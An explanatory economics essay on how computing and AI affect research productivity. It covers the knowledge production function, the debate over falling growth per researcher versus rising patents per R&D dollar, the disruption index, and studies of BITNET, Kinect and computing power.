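# Computing, artificial intelligence and the productivity of research

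## The parts of knowledge production

Research productivity is the amount of new knowledge that a given amount of research effort yields. It matters to economists because most of the long rise in living standards has come from finding new ways of doing things rather than from doing more of the old ones. Income per person in the United States is now some 18 to 20 times its 1870 level. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, illustrated the importance of new methods in a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). Around 1850 the journey from Illinois to California took five or six months by covered wagon, and a jet now makes it in under five hours, which no number of extra wagons could have achieved. Researchers have used computers for decades and now also use machine learning, and economists have tried to find out whether these tools raise research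 productivity, and by how much.

If a laboratory installs new software and publishes twice as many papers the next year, knowledge has not necessarily grown twice as fast. The laboratory may also have doubled its budget. Each paper may contain half as much as before, repeat what a rival laboratory was about to publish, or be wrong in ways nobody has had time to notice. Even if every paper is sound and new, the field's next improvement may take twice the work of the last. Economists separate these possibilities with the knowledge production function, an equation that gives the rate of new knowledge from the number of researchers and the knowledge already accumulated.

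### Why ideas differ from goods

The equation depends on ideas being non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same design at once without using it up. Most goods are rival, so one person's use of them gets in the way of someone else's. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) put the non-rivalry of ideas at the centre of growth theory.

Romer's example was a hard disk drive of his day. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 of them a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Suppose the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. Two factories would then produce three times as much storage, although the firm had only doubled its inputs. Economists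 call this increasing returns, and it arises because the firm has to design the drive only once.

Skills do not work this way. Romer pointed out that teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and that a person who can add cannot be in two places at once.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) compares computers with software. A computer makes one worker more productive, so a million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program can be written once and used by all of them. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. Adding autoworkers increases the number of cars built but not the number per autoworker, while adding researchers produces more ideas that, in principle, benefit everybody. The number of researchers in the world therefore affects the incomes of people outside research too.

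"In principle" covers a few complications. A patent can stop others from making the patented product but not from reading the application and learning from it, which is why Romer described ideas as only partially excludable. Societies can also forget ideas; Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives Roman concrete as an example. And ideas cross borders, so the argument holds much better for the world than for single countries. Singapore's growth, for example, depends partly on discoveries made elsewhere.

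### The equation and its symbols

In Romer's model, the number of new designs per year is θ · S · A, where θ is a constant, S is the number of trained people working in research and A is the stock of knowledge, measured as the number of existing designs. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g = θ · S. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, keeping that number constant sustains 2% growth forever, and doubling it to 2,000 raises growth to 4%.

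Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", because it is made possible by output being proportional to A. He chose this proportionality partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, and he left the matter as an empirical question.

Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, answered it. Models of this type predict that a larger research effort brings faster growth, and the record of the industrialised countries does not fit the prediction. He kept Romer's framework and changed the equation. In the form that economists now commonly use, it reads:

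g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of A, in per cent per year. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they infer A from its effects. For computer chips, A can be the number of transistors on a chip, and for wheat, the yield. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. TFP is a rough measure because it also rises when workers and capital move to better-run firms, even if nobody has invented anything.

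S is the number of researchers, and the exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If two teams race to the same result, the second team adds little, and λ falls below 1. At λ = 3/4, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 1.7. Some economists have suggested that λ could exceed 1, because researchers also help each other. There is no agreed value.

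The exponent β measures how fast further progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates. At β = 0, A drops out and the equation reduces to Romer's. At β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can produce. θ covers everything else that affects how well research goes, including instruments, institutions and software.

Past discoveries can still help researchers when β is positive. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives the absolute amount of new knowledge per year, θ · S^λ · A^φ, where φ = 1 − β. If β is one half, φ is also one half, so when A quadruples, the same researchers add twice as much new knowledge each year because they have more to build on. But the stock is now four times as large, so its percentage growth rate has halved. Past discoveries make the next unit of knowledge harder to find only when β is above 1.

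Much of the disagreement over whether ideas are "getting harder to find" depends on this choice of unit. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define an idea as a proportional improvement, one that raises productivity by a given percentage. They concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

### Research productivity and output per researcher

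Research productivity is the growth rate, g, divided by the research effort behind it, S. Suppose technology grows at 2% a year with 1,000 researchers, and decades later it still grows at 2% a year with 10,000. Research productivity has fallen tenfold, from 0.002 percentage points of growth per researcher to 0.0002, although growth has not slowed.

The equation also divides up the blame. Substituting for g gives

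g / S = θ · S^(λ−1) · A^(−β)

If λ is 1 and θ has not changed, the whole tenfold fall comes from progress getting harder. If λ is 3/4, duplicated work from the tenfold increase in researchers accounts for a factor of about 1.8, and harder progress accounts for the remaining factor of 5.6. The calculation does not assume that later researchers are less able than earlier ones. Bloom and colleagues report falls of this kind in fields from semiconductors to crop yields, and they set λ to 1 in their main results.

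Laboratories buy microscopes and computing time as well as people's hours, so S in these calculations is usually the number of effective researchers, which is research spending divided by a researcher's wage. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains this as the number of scientists the money could employ if all of it went on scientists. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year where a scientist earns $100,000 counts as 100 effective researchers, even if it employs 40 people and spends the rest on equipment. Dividing growth by dollars spent would be misleading because wages rise as technology improves. Research productivity would then appear to fall even where a constant number of people kept up constant growth.

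The price of the laboratory's new software is therefore part of S. If the laboratory doubled its papers by doubling its spending, its research productivity has not risen, even on the generous assumption that each paper is worth as much as before.

Output per researcher counts papers, patents or results per researcher. It need not move with research productivity, because a count gives the same weight to a patent on a new kind of transistor and a patent on a bottle cap. The two have moved in opposite directions in the United States. Fort and colleagues assembled 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms and found that patents per unit of research spending have been rising, according to their abstract in *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Bloom and colleagues divide growth by research effort and get a steep decline. Both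 can be right, because patents per unit of spending are more relevant to whether inventors are still inventing, while growth per unit of research effort is more relevant to what research does for living standards.

The same gap has opened in science since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write, code and reason in words. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) list five measures of research productivity used in the literature: papers per researcher, citations, speed at writing and coding tasks in experiments, novelty, and breakthroughs. Papers, citations and task speed have gone up with AI use, but novelty and breakthroughs show no comparable gain. Papers and citations are also the easiest measures for university committees to count, so they are the ones that help people get jobs.

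### Where a tool can act

New software can speed up a researcher's tasks or replace the researcher entirely. It can also widen a researcher's access to past knowledge or make results easier to check. These effects enter different parts of the equation, and one tool can have several of them.

Speeding up a task raises θ. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split θ into four terms, one for each stage of a research project: finding a question, having an idea about it, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the four terms, so doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles θ. This assumption implies large gains from a tool that greatly improves a single stage. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps mostly with design. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the effect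 of AI as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, the slow tasks that hold back the rest. In his San Francisco talk, he gave his own field as a cautionary example. Statistical software takes seconds to run a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but he saw no sign that economics had sped up to match. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

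If β is above zero, even a tool that raises θ for whole projects does not raise the growth rate permanently. With β = 1, λ = 1 and a constant number of researchers, a tool that doubles θ overnight raises growth from 2% to 4%. Twenty-five years later, A has doubled, which makes progress twice as hard and brings growth back to 2%. Without the tool, growth would have fallen to about 1.3% by then, and the stock of knowledge would be a quarter smaller. The gain is therefore mostly a higher level of knowledge and only partly faster growth.

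A tool that does a researcher's whole job adds to S. The obvious candidate is an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps. This possibility interests growth economists because better training can only partly make up for a lack of people. Charles Jones supposes that each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5%. Twenty years of schooling then raises every researcher's productivity by a fixed multiple, and the same schooling brings no further gain after that. Romer's remark about teaching people to add does not apply to software, since copying a trained program costs almost nothing. But each running copy still takes up a computer, and computers are rival goods.

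Whether such a machine appears as more researchers or as higher research productivity depends on how researchers are counted. A laboratory of 100 researchers might acquire an agent that does the work of 50 more and costs one salary to run. If researchers are counted by work done, the laboratory now has 150, each as productive as before. If they are counted by spending, it has 101 effective researchers, and the cheap machine labour appears as a rise of almost half in research productivity. Knowledge grows at the same speed either way. Comparing two estimates of what AI does for research therefore requires checking which count each one uses.

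Romer first writes a researcher's output as depending on the portion of the total stock of knowledge that the researcher can reach. He then assumes that everyone can reach all of it, so access drops out of his final equation. The assumption is nearly true legally, but nobody can read everything. Benjamin Jones, who calls this problem the "burden of knowledge", cites evidence that papers and patents do worse the further researchers and inventors move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An LLM is trained on a far wider range of text than any person has read. Taken literally, Romer's first version implies that a tool that lets a researcher draw on a fifth of the relevant knowledge instead of a tenth doubles that researcher's output. The gain is limited because nobody can draw on more than all of the relevant knowledge.

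Paper counts miss checking more than any other part of research. Only sound results add to A, and a wrong one that other people trust can waste months of their work. Benjamin Jones notes that an LLM's mistakes are hard to catch where it might help most, outside the user's own expertise, and that a score of 98%, though excellent in an exam, is fatal in a rocket. Castellacci and colleagues describe a model by Grafström in which AI takes over some academic tasks but creates new ones, including verification, and researchers probably end up working more hours. A tool that makes checking faster has the opposite effect, because it frees hours that faster writing would otherwise use up. If the laboratory with the new software can check only ten results a month and now produces twenty, its backlog of unverified results grows by ten each month.

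## How research productivity is measured, and whether it has fallen

To judge whether a tool has raised research productivity, it helps to know whether it was already rising or falling. The best-known estimate, by Bloom and colleagues, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They studied the whole US economy, computer chips, four crops and several areas of medicine, and found that research productivity had fallen in almost every case.

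### Growth divided by research effort

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues took g to be TFP growth, averaged over each decade since the 1930s. To get S, the number of effective researchers, they divided investment in intellectual property products, as recorded in the US national accounts, by the average yearly earnings of men with at least four years of college. Most of that investment is research and development (R&D), but it also includes spending on software, books, music and films.

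By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by a factor of less than two. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year, mostly because effort rose. At this pace research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

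Duplicated work explains little of the fall. With λ at 3/4 instead of 1, duplication from a 23-fold rise in effort would cut research productivity by a factor of about 2.2. The remaining factor of about 19 would come from progress getting harder.

Economy-wide figures can also mislead because a growing economy makes more kinds of product, and its researchers spread out over them. If the number of researchers per product stayed the same, research on each product could be as productive as ever while the total number of researchers grew. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for individual products, where they could also measure improvement more directly.

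| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | −5.1% |
| Computer chips (transistors per chip) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% |
| New medicines | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
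| Heart disease (years of life saved) | 1968–2011 | −3.7% per publication, −7.2% per clinical trial |

Computer chips are the clearest example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown by 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many effective researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

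Chips also have the lowest β of all the cases in which research productivity fell, about 0.2, despite the steep decline. β is roughly the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A grows, and chip density grew enormously. Each doubling of density cut research productivity by only about 13%, but there were so many doublings that research on chips still got harder quickly. For the whole economy β is above 3, so a doubling of TFP would cut research productivity to less than an eighth.

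Crop yields rose by a steady 1.5% or so a year while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold depending on the crop, according to the magazine Asterisk's summary of the results. The two rates in the table come from two counts of that effort. The first covers only research on better seeds, and the second adds research on protecting crops from weeds and pests. Cotton, on the second count, is the only case in the table where research became more productive.

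For new medicines, Bloom and colleagues counted newly approved drugs per effective researcher. For diseases, they divided the years of life saved by falling death rates by the number of publications or clinical trials on the disease. In the mid-1980s there were more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each cancer trial, and by 2006 there was just over one. Cancer research had become more productive in the decade before the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. When publications are the divisor, papers count as effort. If a language model let cardiologists write twice as many papers about the same findings, research productivity would halve by this measure but double by a count of papers per researcher.

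Bloom and colleagues also examined firms listed on US stock exchanges, using growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a proxy for new ideas. Research productivity fell by 4% to 15% a year, depending on the measure and the sample. They regard these data as weaker than the case studies, because listed firms that report R&D are mostly large manufacturers and a firm's sales can rise for reasons unrelated to its ideas. They also left out decades in which a firm shrank, but including those decades, with growth set at 1%, reduced one typical estimate of the annual decline only from 11.1% to 10.3%.

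Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing each year's growth by the same year's researchers, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many later years and also wears out. A constant delay cannot by itself produce the measured decline in research productivity. If effort grows at 4.3% a year and pays off after 20 years, today's growth comes from a workforce less than half the present size, but the same correction applies in every year and leaves the trend unchanged. The trend would change only if the lag lengthened or the growth of effort sped up. The wearing out of knowledge is a more serious problem. A wheat breeder who replaces a variety that a new strain of fungus can attack has done useful research, even though yields have not risen. If knowledge now wears out faster than it used to, growth per researcher falls even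 if researchers find as much as before.

### The decades of the computer

Research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, even as computers spread through research. The one exception was the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered by more than research effort rose, and research productivity edged up from its 1980s level. By the 2000s, research productivity was lower than in the 1980s by a factor of 1.7, and rising research effort accounted for all of that fall.

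Nobody can observe the same decades without computers, so they may still have helped a great deal. If they doubled θ between the 1980s and the 2000s, the other terms in the equation must have cut research productivity by a factor of 3.4 to leave a net fall by a factor of 1.7. If they had no effect on θ, the other terms cut research productivity by a factor of only 1.7. The data fit both cases equally well, but any gain from computers was too small to offset the effect of the other terms.

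The spread of computers also inflates measured research effort, the denominator of research productivity. Bloom and colleagues count software spending as research effort for the whole economy, so a firm that buys a new payroll system appears to do more research. This cannot explain the declines in research productivity for chips and crops, where they used R&D spending in the field itself. Computing power bought for research counts as effort in every field.

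### Patents divided by research effort

Fort and colleagues measured research productivity as patents, rather than growth, per unit of research effort. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of almost every private employer in the country, beginning in 1977. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about one and a half times their starting level by 2012–2016. They adjusted R&D spending for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues divided it by graduates' earnings. Earnings have tended to rise faster than prices, so using them would probably have made the increase larger.

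Older studies had found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues found the same decline when they looked only at listed firms. These firms are the easiest to study, but they account for a shrinking part of American invention, with their share of patents falling from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to about 30% in the 2010s, and firms in software, telecommunications and professional services accounted for much of the difference.

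Increases in R&D spending also seem to produce at least as many additional patents as they used to. In the late 1970s, firms that raised their R&D by 10% went on to obtain about 2.5% more patents. In 2012–2016, the same increase was followed by about 4.6% more. These figures compare each firm with itself over time, so they do not simply reflect better firms spending more, but they could still reflect good years in which a firm's R&D and patents both rise.

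Patents vary widely in importance, so Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis with citations from other firms and with "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar were both higher at the end of the period than at the start. Breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet, dropped sharply, and then began to recover. This pattern suggests that a new technology makes some relatively easy discoveries possible, which researchers then use up.

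One of their own results fits their conclusion less well. They also estimated how many patents firms obtained in each five-year period after allowing for the firms' research effort. A general increase in difficulty should appear in these estimates, since it would affect all firms at once. Only two of the 18 versions fell steadily, but one of those was the plainest, which used granted patents and allowed for R&D spending.

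If firms' research spending still produces patents, the slowdown must come between patenting and growth. Fort and colleagues compared firms' patents with their sales per worker. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. But the growth in sales per worker that firms shared, after allowing for patents, size and age, fell steadily from the early 1990s and by the end of the period was back near its level of the late 1970s.

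### How both findings can hold

The two ratios fit together in one line of arithmetic:

growth / R&D = (patents / R&D) × (growth / patents)

In Fort and colleagues' data, R&D spending roughly tripled from the late 1970s while the growth rate of sales per worker stayed about the same, so growth per R&D dollar fell to about a third. Patents per R&D dollar rose by half, so growth per patent must have fallen to between a fifth and a quarter of its earlier level. Neither side disputes these changes, but they disagree about why growth per patent fell so much.

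Bloom and colleagues argue that the economy is running into diminishing returns. They define an idea as a percentage improvement, so if more patents leave growth unchanged, each patent contains less of an idea than it once did. Fort and colleagues cite as evidence against this the steady link they find between growth in a firm's patent stock and growth in its sales. But a firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to increase its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more, so the link can hold steady even as each patent adds less growth. Fort and colleagues themselves note that more R&D raises the number of new patents without necessarily raising the growth rate of the stock.

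The knowledge production function predicts rising patents per dollar when β is between 0 and 1, because the same number of researchers then adds more new knowledge each year even as percentage growth slows. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is above 3 for the whole economy, which implies that even the absolute amount of new knowledge per researcher has fallen. That is hard to reconcile with rising patents per dollar unless patents have become less substantial or their benefits have stopped reaching the rest of the economy.

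Fort and colleagues lean towards the second possibility and suggest that firms may be learning less from one another, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals away from their ideas. An article in Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who produce better seeds every year that farmers do not buy, so yields stagnate although the research is going well. The article also cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that average productivity growth within US firms had held up while less productive firms gained market share. These explanations are plausible, but Fort and colleagues did not test them directly. Their "other factors" are whatever remains after they account for patents, employment, size and age. They may also miss some growth that moved abroad, because they measure sales only at firms' US sites and many American companies now design products at home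 and manufacture them elsewhere.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) use Census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 instead of patents. They find that an extra dollar of R&D raises a firm's productivity by more than it used to. They also conclude that R&D now becomes obsolete faster and that technological rivalry between firms has risen sharply. Firms may therefore be inventing well but losing the benefit sooner as competitors overtake them, which would look like declining research productivity in the economy as a whole. Their results cover only manufacturing, the sector whose share of patents has shrunk most.

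The dispute affects what to expect from a better research tool. If ideas have become harder to find, a tool that makes them easier to find addresses the main constraint. If the problem is putting inventions to use, the same tool could produce many more patents without raising living standards much. The evidence for rising patents per dollar is strong, and the evidence for falling growth per researcher is stronger, since the fall appears in nearly every field that Bloom and colleagues examined. Nobody has yet shown how much of the gap between these two trends each explanation accounts for.

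### The disruption index

Science produces few patents, so researchers have looked for a measure in the references of papers. The best known is the disruption index, which compares how later papers cite a paper with how they cite the works that it cites. If later authors cite the paper alone, it has displaced its predecessors. If they cite it together with its references, it has built on them. The formula is

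D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Suppose ten later papers exist, of which six cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references. Then D is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, for work that purely consolidates, to 1, for work that purely disrupts.

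In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to millions of papers and patents. Counting citations from the first five years after publication, they found that the average score for papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For drug and medical patents it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The average fell because the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the number of less disruptive ones grew.

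Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that missing references had produced the decline. If a database records no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. Old records often lack references that appear in the printed papers. Such records became rarer over time, which lowers the average score even if science has not changed. A plotting error had hidden these papers from the charts in the *Nature* article, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues simulated random citations but kept the faulty records, they got a similar decline.

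Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that they still found a statistically significant decline in both papers and patents after leaving out works without recorded references and using the data and the version of the index that their critics preferred. They added that their critics' database contains nearly three times as many papers without references as their own. The direction of the trend therefore seems fairly certain, but its size is still uncertain, and the near-total fall in the original averages is a poor guide to it.

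Alexander Petersen and colleagues have pointed out that longer reference lists also lower the index, because a paper that cites more works is more likely to cite both an earlier paper and that paper's sources. Software that makes references easier to find and insert could therefore reduce measured disruption without any change in the research. The index does not measure effort either. It describes the average paper, so it is relevant to research productivity only when combined with a count of the researchers who wrote the papers.

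### The burden of knowledge

Park, Leahey and Funk attributed part of the decline to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. Benjamin Jones had suggested a reason for this narrowing in 2009, in the paper that introduced the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, inventors can study for longer or learn a smaller part of it, and Jones found signs of both. Over time, inventors were older when they got their first patent, specialised more and worked in larger teams.

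Each response reduces what a researcher produces. Starting later reduces output over a career, since someone who starts research at 31 and retires at 65 has 34 working years, about a tenth fewer than the 38 of someone who starts at 27. Specialisation reduces output in any one year, because a project that once needed two people who each understood most of it may now need four who each understand a part. Unless the larger team works faster or produces something better, output per researcher halves. These losses increase with A, so they form part of β in the equation.

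Computers might ease one cause of diminishing returns in research, the burden of knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues suggest that AI could make existing knowledge easier to navigate and let small teams take on work that used to need large ones. If so, AI could reduce the burden of a large stock of knowledge as well as speed up tasks, and it would become more valuable as that stock grew. It would do nothing about the other reason for diminishing returns, that researchers may have made the easiest discoveries first.

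Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which people learned to program with or without a language model. On average, both groups learned equally well. People who asked the model to write solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. A researcher who gets answers without understanding them may not know which question to ask next.

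We still don't know how much of the decline the burden of knowledge explains. Fort and colleagues note that Jones used a model to link inventors' older age at first invention and larger teams to slower growth, but did not test the link in data on output. The table below includes his two indicators with the other measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Which way it has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
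| TFP growth per effective researcher | Growth of the whole economy, relative to research spending | Good ideas that firms do not adopt; delays; knowledge that wears out | Down about 5% a year since the 1930s |
| Chip density or crop yield growth per effective researcher | Improvement in one product | Other qualities of the product; entirely new products | Down for chips and most crops; cotton mixed |
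| New medicines per effective researcher | Newly approved drugs | How much each drug helps patients | Down 3.5% a year, 1970–2015 |
| Years of life saved per publication or trial | Falling death rates from a disease | Other reasons for better survival; the size of each study | Down overall; cancer research improved until the mid-1980s |
| Patents per R&D dollar | Inventions that firms chose to patent | Unpatented ideas; the value of each patent | Up by half among US firms since the late 1970s; down among listed firms |
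| Breakthrough patents per R&D dollar | Patents unlike earlier ones and similar to later ones | Very recent patents | Up overall, with a peak during the computer and internet boom |
| Productivity gain per extra R&D dollar | What research adds to a manufacturer's own productivity | Other sectors; gains that rivals soon cancel | Up, 1976–2018 |
| Papers per researcher | Publications | Whether they are new, important or correct | Up |
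| Disruption index | Whether later authors cite a work without its sources | Research effort; references absent from the database | Down, by a disputed amount |
| Age at first patent and team size | How much preparation and cooperation an invention takes | What the invention is worth | Both up |

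## What computers and networks did for researchers before machine learning

Economists cannot determine from national figures how much computers helped research, but the effects of individual tools are easier to study. Universities joined the early computer networks in different years, and useful tools have occasionally appeared without warning, so economists can compare researchers who had a tool with similar researchers who did not.

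### Networks between universities

BITNET, a forerunner of today's internet, linked universities from 1981 and let their staff exchange email and data files. The City University of New York and Yale joined first. Sixty-six institutions had joined by 1984, and 225 by 1990.

Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, used this staggered arrival to test whether the network helped engineers collaborate. They collected 16,495 papers published in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991, and compared every possible pair of the 270 US universities represented in them. If BITNET made collaboration easier, the number of joint papers by two universities should have risen after both joined, relative to pairs in which one or neither had. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything permanent about a pair, such as an old friendship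 between two departments, and of anything that affected all universities in the same year.

Collaboration between two universities rose by about 40% once both had joined the network, though from a low base, since only about one pair in 750 wrote a paper together in a typical year. It did not change when only one of the two joined. It also did not start rising before both had joined, as it would have if ambitious departments had been expanding anyway. It rose in the year after they connected, and more strongly in the second and third years.

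Pairs of one top-ranked and one middle-ranked university gained most, with a rise of 133%. Pairs of two top universities showed no significant change. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the richer university ran the lasers and robots and sent the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. The effect was strongest for universities near each other, such as MIT and Northeastern in the Boston area, so email seems to have worked best between people who could also meet.

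Middle-ranked universities also published more papers in total after joining BITNET, while the others did not. But the number of papers in the seven journals had no upward trend, so an additional paper from one university displaced one from another. Agrawal and Goldfarb therefore say they cannot tell whether BITNET raised productivity overall.

Individual scientists who publish in any journal face no such ceiling. Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 US institutions over 25 years and noted when each institution joined BITNET. On average, the connection made no significant difference to how many papers a scientist published. Some groups did gain:

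| Group | Change in papers per year with BITNET |
|---|---|
| Women | +13% |
| Scientists 9 to 14 years past the doctorate | about +16% |
| Universities ranked 26 to 50 | +17% |
| Universities ranked below 50 | +6% |
| Universities ranked in the top 25 | no gain |

Women often had less freedom to move for work, which may be why a network helped them more. Scientists at the top 25 universities instead gained by publishing in journals whose articles attract about 11% more citations. Women's papers did not move to better journals.

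Ding and colleagues' 2010 published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, has a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions, in which the average effect of BITNET is positive. Women and scientists outside elite institutions again gained more than the rest, so the evidence on who benefited is firmer than the evidence on the average effect.

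The gains in papers may also overstate the gains in knowledge. Ding and colleagues credited every author with a whole paper, so a paper with four authors counts four times in their totals. BITNET brought women 14% more new co-authors than men, so some of the women's additional papers could reflect more co-authorship of much the same amount of work.

### A cheap sensor and the choice of topics

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 add-on for its Xbox game console that tracked a player's movements without a handheld controller. Within a week a Spanish computer science student released a free driver that let people use the sensor with other machines. Microsoft first threatened to involve the police but soon gave up.

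Before Kinect, engineers who studied motion sensing filmed scenes with ordinary cameras and wrote their own software to work out depth and movement from the flat images. They could instead use a 3D camera, but it cost $10,000 to $20,000, gave a blurry picture and still left them with much of the programming. Kinect did much of that work itself, and a novice could use its output.

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, measured the effect in a large database of computer science and electrical engineering papers from the four years before the launch and the four years after. They matched researchers who worked on motion sensing with others who had a similar record of publications, co-authors and range of topics. Specialists who had published on motion sensing before the launch went from 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while their matches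 fell from 1.21 to 1.15. After adjusting for other differences, the gain was about 9%.

Researchers who took up motion sensing only after the launch gained far more. Their output rose by 65% relative to their matches, and by 36% even without counting the motion-sensing papers themselves. These figures probably overstate the launch's effect by a lot. Furman and Teodoridis could identify newcomers only because they had started something new, and researchers who start new projects are often in a productive spell anyway. Matching people on their record before 2010 cannot account for a grant or a good doctoral student that arrived in 2011. The specialists are a fairer test because they were selected for work they had done before the launch.

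The sensor also changed what people worked on. Furman and Teodoridis used software to sort the abstracts into about 50 topics and counted how many each researcher covered in a year. Specialists covered about 8% more topics than the researchers they were matched with, or a third of a topic, and those who had depended most on motion sensing broadened their work most. One turned to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. Newcomers covered 65% more, or over two additional topics, though the same caveat applies. One of them had worked on sound waves and later combined audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

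The sensor did the specialists' hardest programming but did not push them out, because academics can choose their own tasks. The specialists used the time they saved on other projects. The sensor also let outsiders skip years of training, which eases the burden of knowledge described earlier. Among authors appearing in the database for the first time, the share with a motion-sensing paper rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014.

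Furman and Teodoridis could not separate the effect of automation from that of price. They think automation mattered more, at least for specialists, because a camera was a small part of the cost of running a specialist's laboratory.

### What more computing power bought

In some fields a computer does the central calculation, and researchers can improve their results simply by doing more of it. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compiled records of computing power and performance for weather forecasts, protein folding and oil exploration, and also for chess and Go. In each case they fitted a line of the form

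P = P₀ + b · log₁₀ C

where P is performance, C is computing power and P₀ is a constant. The logarithm means that each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same fixed amount, b.

| Field | What ten times the computing power brought | Share of the variation in performance that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Temperature error one-third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
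| Protein folding | 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory wells 43 percentage points higher | 85%, after removing the trend over time |
| Chess | 242 more rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 more rating points | 49% |

Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the blocks affect one another. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks gives eight times as many, and so about eight times the work. A chess program's work also multiplies as it looks further ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million.

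The typical error of the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Over the decades the agency's computing power grew by about 48% a year, or tenfold every six years, and each tenfold increase cut the error by another third of a degree. The forecasts improved at a steady pace only because computing power grew exponentially.

Moore's law made this affordable. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the next third of a degree would cost ten times the present computing budget, and the one after that a hundred times. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason. They also found that designers had increased their computing power faster than the hardware improved, by spending more. In the knowledge production function, cheaper chips raised θ, but the computing power that came from extra spending was more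 research effort, S.

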